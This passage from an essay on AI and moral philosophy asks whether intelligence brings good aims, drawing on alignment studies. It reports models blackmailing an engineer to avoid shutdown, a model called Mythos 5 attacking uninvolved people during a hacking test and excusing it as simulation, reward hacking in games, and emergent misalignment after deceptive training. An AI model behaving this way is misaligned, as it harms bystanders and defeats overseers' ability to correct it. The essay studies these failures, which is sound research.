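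He may be right about human flesh. But human writing is full of lies, threats and thefts, and these are very plausible next steps for a character who wants something badly. A model that absorbed human values from texts would absorb those too, so it might be capable of blackmail even if it were unlikely to turn anyone into paperclips.

Developers also train models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things and a formula scores the results. Dung points out that developers can make a system very good at earning almost any kind of reward, as long as the rewards aren't too rare. Systems that learn to play video games this way often become extremely skillful at tricks their developers didn't want, such as going round in circles forever to collect points instead of playing properly. If the reward determines what a system is trying to achieve, its skill and its goal are independent,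 much as Bostrom claimed.

Dung leaves open whether this would still be true of a superintelligence. Perhaps a system could learn to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks only from certain kinds of rewards, which would limit the goals it could have. A language model's final goal is also hard to identify, since the model gets some of its habits from human texts and others from rewards. The only way to find out how these influences combine is to observe what the models do.

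### What trained systems do

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a case study in which it gave AI models from several companies a goal in a fictional setting and made it hard to reach honestly. The models preferred an ethical way to reach the goal when there was one. A paperclip maximizer would have no such preference. But when the researchers closed off the ethical options, the models consistently chose to cause harm rather than fail. Some of them, for instance, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

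A more serious case followed in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test, though no harm resulted.

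Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulations. They found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

This looks like an example of Brink's amoralist. However, Mythos 5's written reasoning often concluded, on bad grounds, that the people were only part of a simulation. If that conclusion guided its actions, the model was more like someone shooting at figures in a video game. If the conclusion was only an excuse, the model still doesn't resemble the maximizer, which would have no use for excuses. The model's answers about harm may also have had no connection with what it did during a task, much as Aristotle's drunk can recite Empedocles without understanding him.

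Järviniemi and colleagues don't choose between these explanations. They found similar problems in other companies' models, and they advise researchers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Whatever the explanation, a model that can recognize harm may still cause it.

Other experiments suggest that what a model learns to say about right and wrong can change what it does. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for ways to prevent the kind of misconduct seen in the 2025 case study. They gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, various kinds of extra training, then tested it in fictional situations where it could get its way by using blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

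| Extra training | Average rate of misconduct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15 |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3 |
| Conversations in which the AI advises people about their own dilemmas | Close to 0 |

In the advice conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI, which faced no temptation itself, gave careful advice about whether to do it. Training on these conversations worked as well as training on a set of temptation examples 28 times larger, and the model also did better on a broader test of its conduct. Examples that closely resembled the original tests improved scores on those tests but did not reduce misconduct in separate audits.

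The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In one step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

These results fit Alison Hills's distinction between knowing that an act is wrong and understanding why. Showing the model the right action helped a little, and showing it the reasons helped much more. McDowell might add that learning to describe other people's situations well seems to have changed how the model acted in its own situations.

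But bad training can spread in the same way. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. The model then misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code. For example, it gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was equally flawed in both cases, so the model seems to have learned something from the deception and applied it widely.

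Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, first trained models on documents about how the models were supposed to behave. Two models could then receive identical further training and end up with different values, depending on which documents they had started with.

Moral concepts and conduct therefore seem to be connected in these models, which fits Railton's hypothesis. But the connection can make a model better or worse, depending on what its developers teach it, so this doesn't support the idea that intelligence by itself brings good aims.

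Comparing more and less capable models doesn't support the idea that greater intelligence brings better aims either. Kutasov and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4 was more prone to this kind of misconduct than Claude Sonnet 4, a less powerful model of the same generation. Later Claude models were more capable and behaved better, but Anthropic had also changed their training. In AISI's re-creations of the July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. They also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real situations.

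### Whether these systems understand suffering

Pearce could accept all of AISI's findings about Mythos 5, because he never denied that a machine with only predictive understanding might be dangerous. If Mythos 5 has never felt anything, its attacks don't show what a mind that knew suffering from experience would do.

An internalist can also explain the results. Mythos 5 may have called the attack harmful only in Hare's "inverted commas" sense, reporting what people would say about it. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, similarly thinks that current language models produce apparent moral judgements without moral reasoning, because they can't work out for themselves which principles to follow. An externalist can reply that the model judged the attack harmful but wasn't moved by that judgement. The experiments don't favor either description, because both predict the same answers and the same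 attacks.

The same doubt applies to the more encouraging results. If language models don't make moral judgements, then Claude Sonnet 4 only became more likely to write certain things and less likely to do others, without coming to understand why blackmail is wrong. Someone who thinks understanding leads to caring can't count this as an example, because it may not have involved any understanding.

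People also disagree about whether a language model could suffer. Heylighen thinks it can't, because it has no body to keep alive and nothing can go well or badly for it. But he notes that a growing number of observers suspect these systems are conscious, and that even the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins seems to have become convinced that his Claude chatbot is. Lu leaves open whether a full moral agent would have to be conscious.

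Danziger could prick and pinch his patients, ask what they felt, and so establish that they didn't feel pain. Asking a language model is much less informative, because it learned to talk about pain from people who have felt it. It could describe a toothache convincingly even if it had never felt anything. Its conduct doesn't settle the matter either, because the dispute is about whether understanding suffering changes conduct.

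A better test would need an independent sign that a system had begun to feel something like pain, and nobody yet knows what that sign would be. With one, researchers could see whether the system became more reluctant to hurt people without being trained to be kinder. Greater reluctance would give Pearce the evidence he needs, while no change would be evidence for his critics.
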